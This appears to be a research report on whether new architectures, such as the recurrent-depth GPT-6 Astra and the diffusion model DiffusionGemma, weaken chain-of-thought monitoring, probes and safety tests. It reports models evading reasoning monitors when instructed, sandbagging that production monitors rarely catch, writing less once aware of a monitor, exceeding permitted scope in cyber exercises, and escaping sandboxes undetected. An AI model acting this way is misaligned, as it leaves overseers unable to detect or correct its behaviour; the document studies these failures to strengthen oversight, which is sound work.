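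Depth can also miss danger that comes from many models working together. If many deep models start exchanging activations instead of text, they can do far more hidden computation in total, while the longest single chain of steps may hardly grow. Redwood Research suggests a second measure, the total computation that a group of models can do without passing anything readable between them.

Some looped models save memory by sharing a cache of stored activations between loops. This may let information pass from a late loop on one token to an early loop on the next. If it does, a limit on silent reasoning per token no longer limits silent reasoning across a whole text.

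## GPT-6 Astra: a frontier model released with a changed architecture

Until September 2026, the evidence on looped models came from small research models. Then OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a frontier model that reportedly uses recurrent depth, and published tests in which its reasoning was harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI says the architecture didn't cause the difference. Outsiders can't check this because the company has revealed very little about Astra's design.

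### What OpenAI disclosed about the architecture

On 1 September the technology news site The Information reported that Astra uses recurrent depth, citing an anonymous person with knowledge of the model's development. Hashim explained that the technique is commercially appealing because it gets more performance out of a smaller, cheaper model. The Information also reported that OpenAI was limiting its use of the technique to keep the chain of thought legible.

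In a blog post the same day, OpenAI promised to deploy Astra "with additional chain-of-thought monitoring", according to Gizmodo. The public therefore learned within hours that OpenAI would rely more on reading Astra's reasoning, and that Astra might need to write less of that reasoning down.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied on social media that the evening's reporting was confused and that he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability". The only figure he gave was that the depth of computation in OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He added that chain-of-thought monitoring was getting weaker anyway, "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes". He didn't deny that Astra uses recurrence. When Hashim's publication, Transformer, asked for more detail, OpenAI referred it back to Pachocki's post.

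The figure is partly reassuring because it rules out a model that runs through its layers hundreds of times before writing anything. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, an essay published the next day, uses the figure to estimate that Astra loops through its layers three or four times.

But OpenAI has never published GPT-4's depth, so nobody outside the company can convert the ratio into an absolute depth. The ratio also doesn't compare Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, and interpreting the test results requires that comparison. If both models are within a factor of two of GPT-4's depth, Astra could be up to four times as deep as Sol, or no deeper.

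Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had a different worry. Pachocki's statement would still be true if Astra had a "dial" for depth that OpenAI had set low for now and could easily turn up later, perhaps after a little fine-tuning. The essay's AI-written survey of the research gives mixed evidence on whether that would be worth doing. Geiping and colleagues' model averaged 32 loops in training, but a later and larger looped model with 20 billion parameters uses only two. If extra loops stop helping in big models, OpenAI may gain little by turning up the depth.

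OpenAI released the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) with the model on 3 September. Its section on data and training does not describe the architecture. In the section on monitorability, OpenAI wrote that it was "quite confident" that Astra's greater control over its chain of thought was "not differentially due to any architectural changes". This statement leaves open whether the architecture includes a loop.

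Three days later, Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, called chain-of-thought monitoring OpenAI's "primary bet" for checking whether its alignment methods work, and wrote that the company's ability to rely on it was "progressively diminishing". He gave these causes:

- Models now reason while they talk to people, use tools and work with other AIs. OpenAI has to supervise many of those interactions, which blurs the line it tries to keep around the reasoning.
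- Models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it.
- Better pretraining makes models smarter even when they write no reasoning at all.

The list doesn't include recurrent depth, although a loop would have much the same effect as the last item. Pachocki's essay doesn't mention the technique either. So in the week of the release, OpenAI's only disclosures about the design were one ratio and one sentence about what the architecture had not caused.

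### Ordinary and adversarial tests

OpenAI tested Astra with monitors that had access to different information. In the ordinary tests, Astra did a task and the monitor, GPT-5.6 Sol, answered a question about what Astra had done. The score combines the share of real cases the monitor catches with the share of innocent cases it correctly clears, so a monitor can't score well by flagging everything. In the adversarial tests, OpenAI gave Astra a reason to evade the monitor, usually by telling it to.

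| Monitor | What it could see | Ordinary conditions, compared with Sol | Adversarial conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoT-only | The inputs and the chain of thought | Worse at most lengths of CoT | Missed far more than it did with Sol |
| Action-only | The inputs, outputs, tool calls and their results | Better | Caught much more sabotage than the CoT-only monitor |
| Full-context | All of this together | Worse at most lengths of output | Caught nearly all sabotage, but little deliberate underperformance |

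OpenAI uses the full-context kind to watch Astra in practice, so that row matters most.

In ordinary conditions, most of the drop came from Astra writing less. Its chains of thought were shorter, often left out evidence the monitor needed, and were sometimes empty. When OpenAI compared chains of thought of the same length, the gap largely closed in several tests. It remained in a test involving destructive actions and in one involving patients' opinions on health questions. There, a change the testers had made to the prompt influenced Astra's answers, but its chain of thought gave a reason that seemed unrelated to the change.

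Comparing Astra and Sol at equal lengths is a fair way to find out why the score fell, but it understates the problem for anyone running the monitor, who has to work with whatever Astra writes. At medium reasoning effort, Astra wrote much less than Sol and scored lower on almost every test.

The higher action-only score is partly good news, because Astra's final answers more often disclosed what had influenced them. In another test, the score rose because Astra hid leaked information less skillfully than Sol did. OpenAI noted that this didn't mean Astra was trying less hard to hide it.

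The largest change was in controllability. In chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed instructions about its reasoning 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5 Thinking. The rate rose on all three sets of questions and for all eight kinds of instruction.

In one example, OpenAI asked a trivia question and told the models to think about anything else. Sol kept trying to work out the answer. Astra described sunlight on a wooden desk, then answered correctly. The question needed memory more than reasoning, so the example mainly shows how well Astra can control its text, not that it can hide a long calculation.

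OpenAI also told Astra to misbehave in staged tasks and conceal it. Astra evaded the monitor that read only its chain of thought much more often than Sol did. In one test, Astra wrote less after learning that such a monitor was present, although nobody had told it to hide anything. A specialised monitor that could also see Astra's actions caught nearly all the sabotage. OpenAI's production system, which ranks alerts by urgency, sometimes ranked the sabotage too low to page the security team.

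Sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test, is harder to catch because a wrong answer looks like an honest mistake. On a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, OpenAI told the models to get some questions wrong without being detected. The CoT-only monitor caught the sandbagging in fewer than 11% of cases for Astra and in nearly all cases for Sol. The first layer of OpenAI's production monitoring, which had access to everything, caught almost no sandbagging by either model. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch covert sandbagging.

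Astra was much worse at hiding a secret task when the task needed a lot of thought. OpenAI asked it to solve hard maths problems on the side while it worked on software, using problems that took Astra between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens. Astra could solve them, but the full-context monitor detected the side task every time. OpenAI infers that the risk of evasion may be largely confined to misbehaviour that doesn't require a chain of thought.

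The inference is reasonable, though a model might still use its chain of thought for the innocent-looking parts of a harmful plan. It also means the risk grows as models learn to do more without writing anything down.

### The UK test without a chain of thought

Before Astra's release, the UK's AISI tested models on competition maths problems that they had to answer without written working. It then estimated each model's time horizon, which is how long a person would take to solve a problem that the model has an even chance of solving. Astra's time horizon was 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol.

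AISI warned that contamination might have inflated the result, since Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. AISI also had little time for testing and didn't check whether Astra could evade a monitor. It concluded that Astra has abilities that could help it do so.

OpenAI also found in its own tests that Astra can do far more with its reasoning switched off than earlier models can. The company doesn't plan to offer that setting to customers, so independent researchers can't easily repeat the experiment.

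AISI also ran its own test of controllability, in which Astra complied in 93% of cases and Sol in 48%. Astra's raw reasoning was more compressed than Sol's and contained more phrases with no clear meaning, although AISI could generally follow it. In long simulated cybersecurity tasks, up to 80% of the reasoning summaries that OpenAI provides to outside users were missing, which would leave an outside monitor with little to read.

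### Did the architecture cause the drop?

OpenAI attributes the change mainly to greater capability. It found that Astra's control over its chain of thought increased during reinforcement learning, which hadn't happened with earlier models. It also found that this control tends to rise with the ability to work without a chain of thought. OpenAI is "fairly confident" that it put no significant direct pressure on the chain of thought in training. Korbak, who works at OpenAI, wrote in a public post that the drop in monitorability came from a jump in intelligence, not from the architecture. The system card makes a narrower claim, denying only that the architecture caused the change in controllability.

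Outside critics, including researchers at Redwood Research, think the architecture may have contributed. OpenAI hasn't published the evidence behind its confidence, and the correlation it cites fits either explanation. If the ability to work without a chain of thought is correlated with the ability to control it, a loop could affect both.

A rough calculation shows why the suspicion is reasonable. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* cites earlier research on open models in which a model needed only 1.3 times as many layers to double its time horizon without a chain of thought. At that rate, doubling the number of layers would multiply the time horizon by about six:

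2^(log 2 ÷ log 1.3) ≈ 6.2

AISI measured an increase of about 8.6 times between Sol and Astra. If Astra were twice as deep as Sol, depth alone could account for much of that increase. But this assumption is very uncertain because OpenAI hasn't disclosed the ratio of their depths. The researchers also weren't very confident in the figure of 1.3, and running the same layers again probably helps less than adding new ones.

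But the same essay contains Joey Yudelson's estimate that a model would need six to eight times as many layers to become twice as good at evading monitors in one well-known test of sabotage. By that estimate, doubling the number of layers would improve evasion only slightly, even if it greatly improved mental arithmetic.

The rise in controllability is even harder to attribute to a loop. It happened during reinforcement learning, and it isn't obvious why extra passes through the layers would teach a model to write in alternating capitals. But in OpenAI's earlier research, reinforcement learning had reduced controllability. Something about the training, or how it interacts with the model, has changed, and OpenAI was still investigating the cause when it released Astra.

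On 22 September OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model with the same types of data and training as Astra. Its controllability was 23.2%, much closer to GPT-5.6 Sol's than to Astra's, and it didn't become evasive when it learned about a monitor. OpenAI hasn't revealed whether GPT-6 Sol has a loop. Knowing this would make the comparison useful but not decisive, because GPT-6 Sol is also less capable than Astra, and both explanations predict that a less capable model without a loop would be easier to monitor.

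Capability and training probably explain a good part of the drop, particularly in controllability. The loop could have contributed anywhere from a negligible to a large amount, and its effect is most likely to appear in what Astra can do without writing.

To separate the causes, OpenAI would need to train a looped model and an unlooped one on the same data, with the same reinforcement learning. Because the loop might make one model more capable, it would have to compare versions that score equally well on ordinary benchmarks, rather than the finished models. It could then measure how well each works without a chain of thought, how much each controls its chain of thought, and how often a monitor catches each one. A third model, with extra layers instead of loops, would show whether any difference came from looping itself or from added depth of any kind.

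| Comparison | Result if capability is the cause | Result if the loop is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Looped and unlooped models with equal benchmark scores | Equally easy to monitor | The looped model is harder to monitor |
| One looped model, run with more or fewer loops | Monitorability changes only as much as the benchmark scores would predict | Monitorability changes by more than that |
| Astra and earlier models, with silent reasoning plotted against general capability | Astra is on the trend line | Astra is above the line |

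OpenAI could run the experiment on small models, which take little compute to train, but they might not show an effect that appears only in large ones. Varying the loops in Astra itself would avoid that problem, if the model works at other settings. Outsiders could attempt the comparison with earlier models, which is close to what Greenblatt asked for, but Astra could be above the line for other reasons, including the change in training.

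### Which alignment findings relied on the chain of thought

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of the release, reports that Astra is better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol but harder to monitor. In the system card, OpenAI says the better alignment is why it is confident in releasing the model despite the loss of monitorability. That justification holds only if the evidence of better alignment doesn't depend on reading the chain of thought.

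OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to Codex, its coding agent, and simulated how Astra and Sol would have continued them. A monitor flagged 34 serious cases of misbehaviour by Astra and 73 by Sol. But OpenAI wrote that it "determined misalignment by judging the model's chain of thought", and its other tests show that Astra's chain of thought contains less incriminating material. Part of the difference could therefore be due to misbehaviour by Astra that the monitor did not detect.

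OpenAI also checked whether Astra was behaving well because it suspected a test. After removing the cases in which either model mentioned such a suspicion, OpenAI found that Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. This check has the same weakness, because it doesn't remove cases in which a model suspected a test but didn't mention it.

| Finding | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
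| Serious flags in simulated Codex work | 34 | 73 | Chain of thought |
| Speculated about contacting other agents during a hacking test | Under 4% | 43% | Chain of thought |
| Tried to get around a warning | 19% | 64% | Actions |
| Attacked an off-limits system planted as bait | 0% | 55.4% | Actions |
| Caused a harmful outcome in simulated office work | 3.4% | 18.8% | Actions |
| Followed improper instructions on a message board | 0% | 52% | Actions |

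The findings based on actions are the stronger ones, because an attack on the bait counts whether or not the model wrote about it first, and the differences are too large to dismiss. OpenAI also built some of these tests after it finished training Astra, so the model can't have trained on them.

A model might avoid the bait because it respects limits or because it has recognised it as bait, and the easiest way to tell is to read its reasoning. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra voiced suspicion of being tested in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning effort. Given those rates of suspicion and only three days of testing, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw weren't substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

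Because the monitor is weaker, testers learn less when Astra writes nothing suspicious than they would with Sol, but they still learn something when it writes that it suspects a test. The chain of thought can still be very informative. In AISI's alignment tests, Astra sometimes attacked targets outside the permitted scope of simulated cybersecurity exercises, and in every one of those runs that was sampled, its reasoning showed that it had considered the scope.

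The problem also affects tests of dangerous capabilities. Astra reached OpenAI's "Critical" level for cybersecurity, and sandbagging can't produce a high score. But OpenAI also found that Astra was below "Critical" for biology and below "High" for AI self-improvement. Those findings assume that Astra was trying, and OpenAI had just found that it probably couldn't detect covert sandbagging. OpenAI reported no sign that Astra had sandbagged in these tests, but a lack of signs is now weaker evidence than it was for Sol.

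### The commitments OpenAI still met

The chain introduced at the start of the report fits this case fairly well. The commitment is to monitor Astra for misalignment. The claim behind it is that OpenAI would probably notice serious misbehaviour in time to act. The tool is a monitor that reads the model's chain of thought and actions, and the assumption is that misbehaviour will show up in one or the other. With Astra, that assumption is weaker for misbehaviour that needs little written reasoning and involves no obviously incriminating action.

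Yet OpenAI kept its promises about monitoring, and in some respects did more than before. As far as it could tell, it hadn't trained directly on the chain of thought. It published the monitorability and controllability results it had committed to. It also extended misalignment monitoring to customers' use of Astra with tools, except in one older interface where the model can't reason and use tools at the same time. But a company could have extended its monitoring in this way even if the monitor no longer worked.

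OpenAI's tiers for the risk of losing control of a model are harder to apply. The definition of Tier 2 includes the ability to reliably evade chain-of-thought monitoring. Astra could often evade a monitor that was given only its chain of thought, but rarely one that was also given its actions. Whether Astra meets that part of the definition depends on which kind of monitor OpenAI meant.

OpenAI looked for the loss, measured it and announced it on the day of release, so this was not silent invalidation in the full sense. OpenAI kept quiet only about the architecture. Without the leak, readers of the system card would have had only the phrase "any architectural changes" to suggest that the design might matter.

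OpenAI also uses classifiers that detect harmful content from patterns in Astra's activations. It trains and tunes them separately for each model because the patterns differ, so a classifier built for Sol would obviously be unsuitable for Astra. A chain-of-thought monitor, however, can process any model's text, so it will be retested on a new model only if someone decides to do it.

### A promise with an unstated limit

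In the system card, OpenAI promised that it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" without new ways to show that a model's alignment carries over to unfamiliar situations, but it didn't specify the limit.

The word "further" makes Astra the starting point, so the loss between Sol and Astra doesn't count. OpenAI also didn't say which measure it would use. Astra had improved on Sol by the action-only measure but got worse by the other two. A future model could likewise improve on one measure and get worse on another, and OpenAI could decide afterwards which mattered.

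The exception is sensible in principle. OpenAI is working on monitors that read activations and on training models to confess to misbehaviour, and it would make little sense to reject a model that such methods could oversee better. But OpenAI itself would judge whether a new method was good enough. The promise also doesn't specify whether OpenAI would stop training a model that reached the limit, keep it inside the company or delay its release.

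Even a precise limit would depend on a test that a model might be able to manipulate. When OpenAI told Astra to be less monitorable, its score on one test fell. Astra couldn't raise the score on request, which is reassuring, but a model that can make itself less monitorable could behave normally during the test and reveal less afterwards.

OpenAI said it would share more about its approach in the coming months. Pachocki wants to go further than the promise in the card, and called for widely mandated safety bars that outside auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce. He also wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, and he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until such bars existed.

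### Developments up to December 2026

On 29 September OpenAI extended the system card to cover "dots", always-on agents powered by Astra that handle recurring work and follow up by email and Slack. It tested them on series of tasks in which permissions often changed partway through, and saw no severe breaches. But when it raised the number of tasks in the middle of a series from five to ten, the share of runs flagged for moderate overreach rose from 8.6% to 19.7%. Long-running work may also be harder to monitor, because AISI had preliminary evidence that Astra's reasoning is less legible in the later turns of a long test.

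To judge whether OpenAI is keeping its promise about monitoring, outsiders need each later model's results from the same three monitors, at the same chain-of-thought lengths, to compare with Astra's. A single overall score could hide a decline in the full-context monitoring that OpenAI relies on.

AISI's report of 2 December gave higher figures for maths without a chain of thought than those from September, but showed a similar jump. According to 凤凰网科技, Astra could solve problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while no earlier model AISI had tested could solve problems that would take longer than about six minutes.

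The report also covered a test in which the monitor saw only a model's actions, not its chain of thought. AISI asked models to break out of a sandbox, an environment that restricts what they can reach. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of attempts by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The rate for an unidentified newer model was 32%.

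The figure for Mythos 5.2 leaves out the 64% of runs in which it refused to try. It escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. AISI also tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

These results give some support to OpenAI's view that greater capability is making models harder to monitor. Mythos 5.2 comes from a different developer, and a shorter chain of thought can't explain the failures of a monitor that doesn't read it. The results don't settle the dispute over Astra, whose actions were easier to monitor than Sol's in OpenAI's ordinary tests. AISI still considers monitoring useful, but it saw no sign that the trend would reverse on its own.

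## Whether interpretability tools and safety tests carry over to other architectures

OpenAI's tests compared Astra with an older model that differed from it in training, capability and possibly architecture. Google DeepMind made a cleaner comparison in June 2026, when it audited DiffusionGemma, a text diffusion model it had built from one of its ordinary transformers. Most of the audit's results were reassuring, and no developer has published a fuller re-validation after a change of architecture. Other researchers have adapted individual methods from transformers to recurrent and hybrid models. Most still work once rebuilt for the new model, but a finished tool, such as a trained probe, often can't be reused unchanged.

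### Google DeepMind's audit of DiffusionGemma

DiffusionGemma writes in blocks of 256 tokens. It starts with random tokens and revises the whole block in up to 48 passes, called denoising steps, although it usually stops after 12 to 16. Each step passes the current draft to the next, along with a vector (a long list of numbers) for every position that blends the tokens the model predicts are likely there. A person can read the draft but not the vectors. After finishing a block, the model adds it to the text and starts another.

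*How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* divides transparency into two parts. Variable transparency means that people can understand snapshots of the model's state partway through its work. Algorithmic transparency means that they can use those snapshots to reconstruct how the model reached its output.

The original transformer, Gemma 4 26B A4B, has an opaque serial depth (the longest chain of computation that passes through nothing readable) of at most 21,235. DiffusionGemma's depth depends on whether the vectors passed between its steps count as readable. If they don't, the chain runs through all 48 steps and the depth is 608,016, or 28.6 times Gemma 4's. If they do, the chain covers only one step and the depth is 23,571, or 1.1 times Gemma 4's. Normal use takes fewer steps, so the higher figure would be about a third as large.

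To find out which figure is fairer, the researchers first limited what the vectors could carry. At each position they kept only the tokens with a probability of at least 3% and replaced the other probabilities with a single average. The model did as well as before on coding, maths and science benchmarks. They then examined the remaining tokens on 800 prompts from real users. Even in the first steps, more than 85% of these tokens matched, or were similar in meaning to, a token the model finally wrote at that position or nearby, so the vectors mostly held guesses about the text to come.

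This is good but incomplete evidence for the lower figure. The cut-down vectors still carry the exact probabilities of the surviving tokens, so they could pass along a small amount of unreadable information. The benchmark scores are also averages, and the researchers don't know whether the model needs the removed information for particular problems. Under Redwood Research's stricter rule, the model still counts as deep.

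Even the software that measures depth doesn't suit every architecture. Gemma 4 26B A4B and DiffusionGemma are both mixture-of-experts models, and the software counts the work of sorting tokens among the experts as part of the depth, although sorting only makes the model run faster and can't help it reason. Gemma 4 31B, a larger model without experts, had a measured depth of just 13,750. The ratio between the two mixture-of-experts models is more reliable than either model's number, because both numbers contain the same error.

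The researchers then compared how easy the two models are to monitor, using twelve public test sets of the kinds that Guan and colleagues developed. Six of the sets allowed a comparison, and on those the models were about equally easy to monitor. In five of the others, at least one of the models barely reacted to the testers' change to the prompt, so the monitor had nothing to find, and in the last, DiffusionGemma never misbehaved.

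The six sets that dropped out include the only test of deliberate underperformance and the only test of lying about a finished task. The remaining sets are mostly exam questions with hints, problems that require a known theorem, and a dispute in which the user gives an opinion. The result therefore shows that a monitor can follow ordinary reasoning in DiffusionGemma. It provides much less evidence that a monitor can catch deception, which is the main purpose of such monitors in developers' commitments.

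DiffusionGemma also wrote shorter chains of thought than Gemma 4 on every test. Shorter reasoning is usually harder to monitor, so a tie with Gemma 4 is a somewhat better result than it looks. But most of the answers ran over several blocks, and DiffusionGemma, like an ordinary model, has to write out one block before it can continue to the next. A future model with much longer blocks could finish its reasoning inside one.

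### What the audit couldn't explain

Algorithmic transparency was harder. The researchers asked DiffusionGemma how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800, and told it to give the answer before the reasoning. By the fourth step its answer was 9. Over the next three steps it filled in the reasoning below the answer, then changed the answer to 8. Someone who read only the finished text would think the answer came first.

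In another test, the model had to continue a number sequence in which each term depends on earlier ones, replacing any final digit 3 with "Gold". An ordinary model would have to remember the hidden digit. DiffusionGemma sometimes wrote the 3, used it to work out the later terms, and only then replaced it with "Gold". The reasoning depended on the 3, but the final output doesn't include it, so a monitor would need the intermediate drafts to see it.

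The model can also hold two versions of a sentence at once. While it was unsure whether the number of squares had one digit or two, it gave about equal weight to two copies of the following text, one shifted by one position. The researchers have so far seen this only with spacing. If a model could do the same with two different plans, a monitor would have to work out which fragments belonged to which plan.

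The researchers don't know how often any of this happens or what triggers it. The logit lens, a simple technique that translates a model's internal numbers into the tokens they most resemble, worked well on the vectors between denoising steps. But the researchers struggled to get it to work on the layers inside a step, and they don't know why. In its summary of the audit, Google DeepMind concluded that DiffusionGemma isn't significantly less transparent than Gemma overall, but that its algorithms are harder to understand than those of a model that writes one token at a time.

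The audit covered the architecture well but the safety tools less well. The team didn't run production monitors on DiffusionGemma, and a monitor that read the likely tokens at every step would need much longer prompts and cost more to run. The researchers also warn that the good results may come from the way Google trained this model. For example, the design pushes the model's vectors towards the vectors that represent real tokens. A similar model might be much less readable after a lot of reinforcement learning.

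### Activation probes

A developer with a new architecture can train new probes or try to reuse the old ones. The evidence so far suggests that training new ones works well. The first careful test, *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (Paulo, Marshall and Belrose, 2024), compared a transformer with Mamba, a state-space model that carries forward a fixed-size memory instead of looking back at every earlier token. The two models had about three billion parameters each and were trained on the same data, so they are close to a matched pair, which nobody has for Astra.

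Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned versions of both models to give wrong answers whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. They then trained probes on easy questions without Bob and tested whether the probes could still pick out the right answer to hard questions with Bob. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the simplest kind of probe scored 0.78 on Mamba and 0.75 on the transformer. A related method for flagging questions with Bob as abnormal scored slightly lower on Mamba (0.82) than on the transformer (0.85).

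Reusing an old probe is much harder, and architecture is only part of the reason. A probe is a list of weights, one for each number in the model's activations. Two models trained separately use those numbers differently, even when they have the same size and design. To avoid this problem, *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) describes each example by its distance from a few hundred shared examples. These descriptions have the same form for every model, whatever its size or design.

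With this method, probes moved to a new model kept at least 85% of their advantage over guessing on average, but the losses were uneven. A probe for unsafe answers fell from 0.95 to 0.86 on one dataset, and a probe for the correct answers to trick questions fell from 0.89 to 0.73. Bakker and Louizos also found that a moved probe can fail even when a probe trained on the new model would work well. All their models were ordinary transformers, so some loss occurs even without a change of architecture.

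In *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, Alpman and Altun (2026) moved probes between all 30 ordered pairs of six models. One of the models was a hybrid, Qwen3.5-9B, which mixes attention with a recurrent layer called Gated DeltaNet. They ran 600 ordinary sentences through each model and used the results to rotate one model's activations into line with another's. Probes for properties of the prompt, such as whether it was harmful, kept between 94% and 99.5% of their advantage over guessing.

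These figures are medians over 30 pairs, 10 of which include the hybrid. A median can look good even when a third of the results are poor, so these figures give little assurance about hybrids.

Probes for the model's own behaviour did worse. Alpman and Altun tested probes for sycophancy, where a model changes its answer to agree with the user. After the move, the score of one common kind of probe fell from 0.82 to 0.62, leaving little more than a third of its original advantage over guessing. A simpler kind, which compares averages, fell from 0.78 to 0.71. About a third of that loss came from different models being sycophantic on different prompts, and the rest from the probe itself no longer fitting the new model.

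Deception, like sycophancy, is a behavior of a particular model, so a developer who reuses a deception probe should expect results closer to those for sycophancy than to those for harmful prompts.

Depending on the task, a new probe trained on only about 4 to 57 labelled examples from the new model matched one transferred from another model. Alpman and Altun recommend retraining whenever the original texts are available, and OpenAI already does this with its activation classifiers. It is harder to find real examples of the behaviour to test on, and for deception these are scarce whatever the architecture.

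Further training that leaves the architecture unchanged does less damage to probes. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) applied a base model's probe, without adjustment, to models made by training that base model further. The probe still worked, although the direction that separates safe from unsafe prompts had rotated.

### Sparse autoencoders

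A sparse autoencoder breaks a model's activations down into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. Ideally each feature stands for one concept that a person can name. *Towards Universality* (2024) compared the features of Mamba and a transformer and found most of them quite similar. The two architectures also continued patterns from earlier in the text in much the same way, apart from a small difference in which position holds the information. The researchers warned that rare features, which autoencoders tend to miss, might differ more.

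A more recent paper, *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (Nagaraj, Oruganti et al., 2026), is compatible with widespread similarity but adds little to the case for it. The paper reports that 99.98% of the features in a small Mamba model align with a feature in a small transformer. However, even the best match scored only 0.41, which means that the two features were active together on 41% of the tokens where either was active. Nagaraj and colleagues chose the cut-off for "aligned", 0.35, after seeing the range of scores, and they had no baseline from random pairs.

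These comparisons covered the activations that pass between layers, which have the same form in both kinds of model. Recurrent models also have a memory that transformers lack. In Gated DeltaNet, each token adds a small table of numbers to the memory, and later tokens read from it. An ordinary autoencoder learns lists of numbers, so it can't replace one of these tables. *WriteSAE* (Young, 2026) introduces an autoencoder that learns tables instead.

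Young tested the new tool by replacing one of a model's memory updates with the autoencoder's version. If the tool captures what the update does, this should change the model's predictions less than removing the update would. It did at 92.4% of the positions tested in a Qwen3.5 model with 0.8 billion parameters, and at 88.1% in a small Mamba-2 model. In a Qwen3.5 model with four billion parameters, the figure was 48%, no better than chance.

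The failure on the larger model shows how a tool can stop working without an obvious sign. Developers commonly judge an autoencoder by how accurately it reconstructs the model's internal numbers, and by that measure the tool was better on the larger model. Only the replacement test showed the problem. Young attributes the failure to the training objective rather than the architecture, which may be right, since both Qwen models use the same kind of memory. A formula that accurately predicted the effect of a change in the smaller Qwen model also failed on the larger one and on Mamba-2, whose memory works differently.

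Many diffusion models start from a sequence of blanks and fill it in gradually. *DLM-Scope* (2026) had to choose whether to train its autoencoders on positions that were still blank or on positions that already held text, a choice that doesn't exist in an ordinary language model. DiffusionGemma starts from random tokens instead of blanks, so a tool made for one kind of diffusion model wouldn't necessarily work on another.

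Some evidence about latent reasoning is encouraging. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* cites several studies of CODI, a method that teaches a model to compress its written reasoning into vectors. In these studies, the logit lens could translate the intermediate steps back into tokens. But CODI learns from written reasoning, and if a model learned to reason in vectors through reinforcement learning alone, its reasoning might be much harder to translate.

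### Steering

Steering means pushing a model's behaviour in some direction by changing its activations while it runs. Testers can use it to check whether a feature controls the behaviour that seems to go with it.

Paulo and colleagues steered two recurrent models, Mamba and RWKV, with the same method that others had used on transformers. It worked, but often more weakly than on transformers. Steering changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 15 percentage points in Mamba, compared with 20 in the matched transformer. On sycophancy and refusal, RWKV responded less than a transformer of similar size, but more steadily. Paulo and colleagues could also steer by changing the model's memory directly, which added a little to the effect.

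Other steering methods have no obvious target in a recurrent model. Researchers often steer a transformer through its attention heads, which Mamba lacks. Sunku Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, looked instead for the parts of a layer that respond most strongly when new input updates the memory. Multiplying their activations by two or five raised scores by an average of 8.27% across seven models and six benchmarks.

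This result is useful, but it doesn't show that researchers can find and control a specific mechanism in Mamba. The method selected 668 of the 768 candidates in the layer, so it is closer to amplifying the whole layer. A safety team would want a much more selective method.

All these studies used models far smaller than Astra, and none isolates the effect of a mixture of experts. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research for AI safety, finds that the field's classic methods focus almost entirely on transformers. It lists basic questions about recurrent models that this work hasn't addressed, including how to trace cause and effect from one memory update to the next.

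### Refusals and other behavioural tests

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, then test whether they do. None of the twelve test sets in the DiffusionGemma audit measures refusals. A developer shouldn't assume that refusal results from an autoregressive model, which writes one token after another, hold for a diffusion model.

The first few words of an autoregressive model's answer strongly influence the rest. Once the model has written "I can't help with that", it usually continues to refuse. Testers can therefore check whether it still refuses when they write the opening of the answer themselves and let the model continue. A diffusion model fills in a whole block at once and can revise the beginning. A tester could choose words in advance anywhere in the block, so a test that only controls the opening covers fewer of the ways the model might fail.

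A model that can revise its opening could also be safer, because it could detect partway through that an answer is harmful and change it to a refusal. But DiffusionGemma sometimes settles on an early answer and can't change it, even when its later reasoning supports a different one. Only tests on a given model can show whether it is safer than an ordinary one.

Alignment tests also need checking before anyone relies on their results. Many give the model a temptation or a nudge, such as a hint in an exam question. If the new model ignores the nudge, the test can't show whether it would have admitted to being influenced. Five of the twelve test sets dropped out of the audit for this reason. In the sixth, DiffusionGemma never lied about a task it couldn't do. That is a good result, but it doesn't show whether the model was more honest or just wasn't tempted.

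### Capability evaluations

Capability evaluations seem independent of architecture because they score only the answer. The researchers gave DiffusionGemma the same coding, maths and science benchmarks they would have given an ordinary model. But a low score may understate what a model with a different architecture can do, because some of the usual ways to get a model to do its best were designed for transformers.

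Putting worked examples in the prompt is a common way to improve a transformer's performance. Sunku Mohan and colleagues report that state-space models are often poor at learning from such examples and at finding information in a long text. A test that relies on a long prompt full of examples could therefore underestimate Mamba's capabilities. The researchers' steering method improved the scores without further training, and a tester who used only techniques from transformers would have missed that improvement.

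The software around a model can also make test results misleading. When an AI agent calls a tool, such as a web search, the software normally stops the model, runs the tool and adds the result to the text. A model that drafts 256 tokens at once may already have written past the tool call and made up the result. Testers would have to adapt the software before they could treat a failure as a sign of weakness in the model.

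Some tests would measure something different on the new model. To find out what a model can do without a chain of thought, testers tell it to answer immediately, as AISI did with Astra. An ordinary model then has only one pass to work out the first word of its answer. DiffusionGemma could obey the same instruction but still use the rest of the block as scratch paper and correct its answer afterwards, as it did with the square numbers. Its score would be comparable with Astra's only if the testers also limited the length of the block or the number of denoising steps.

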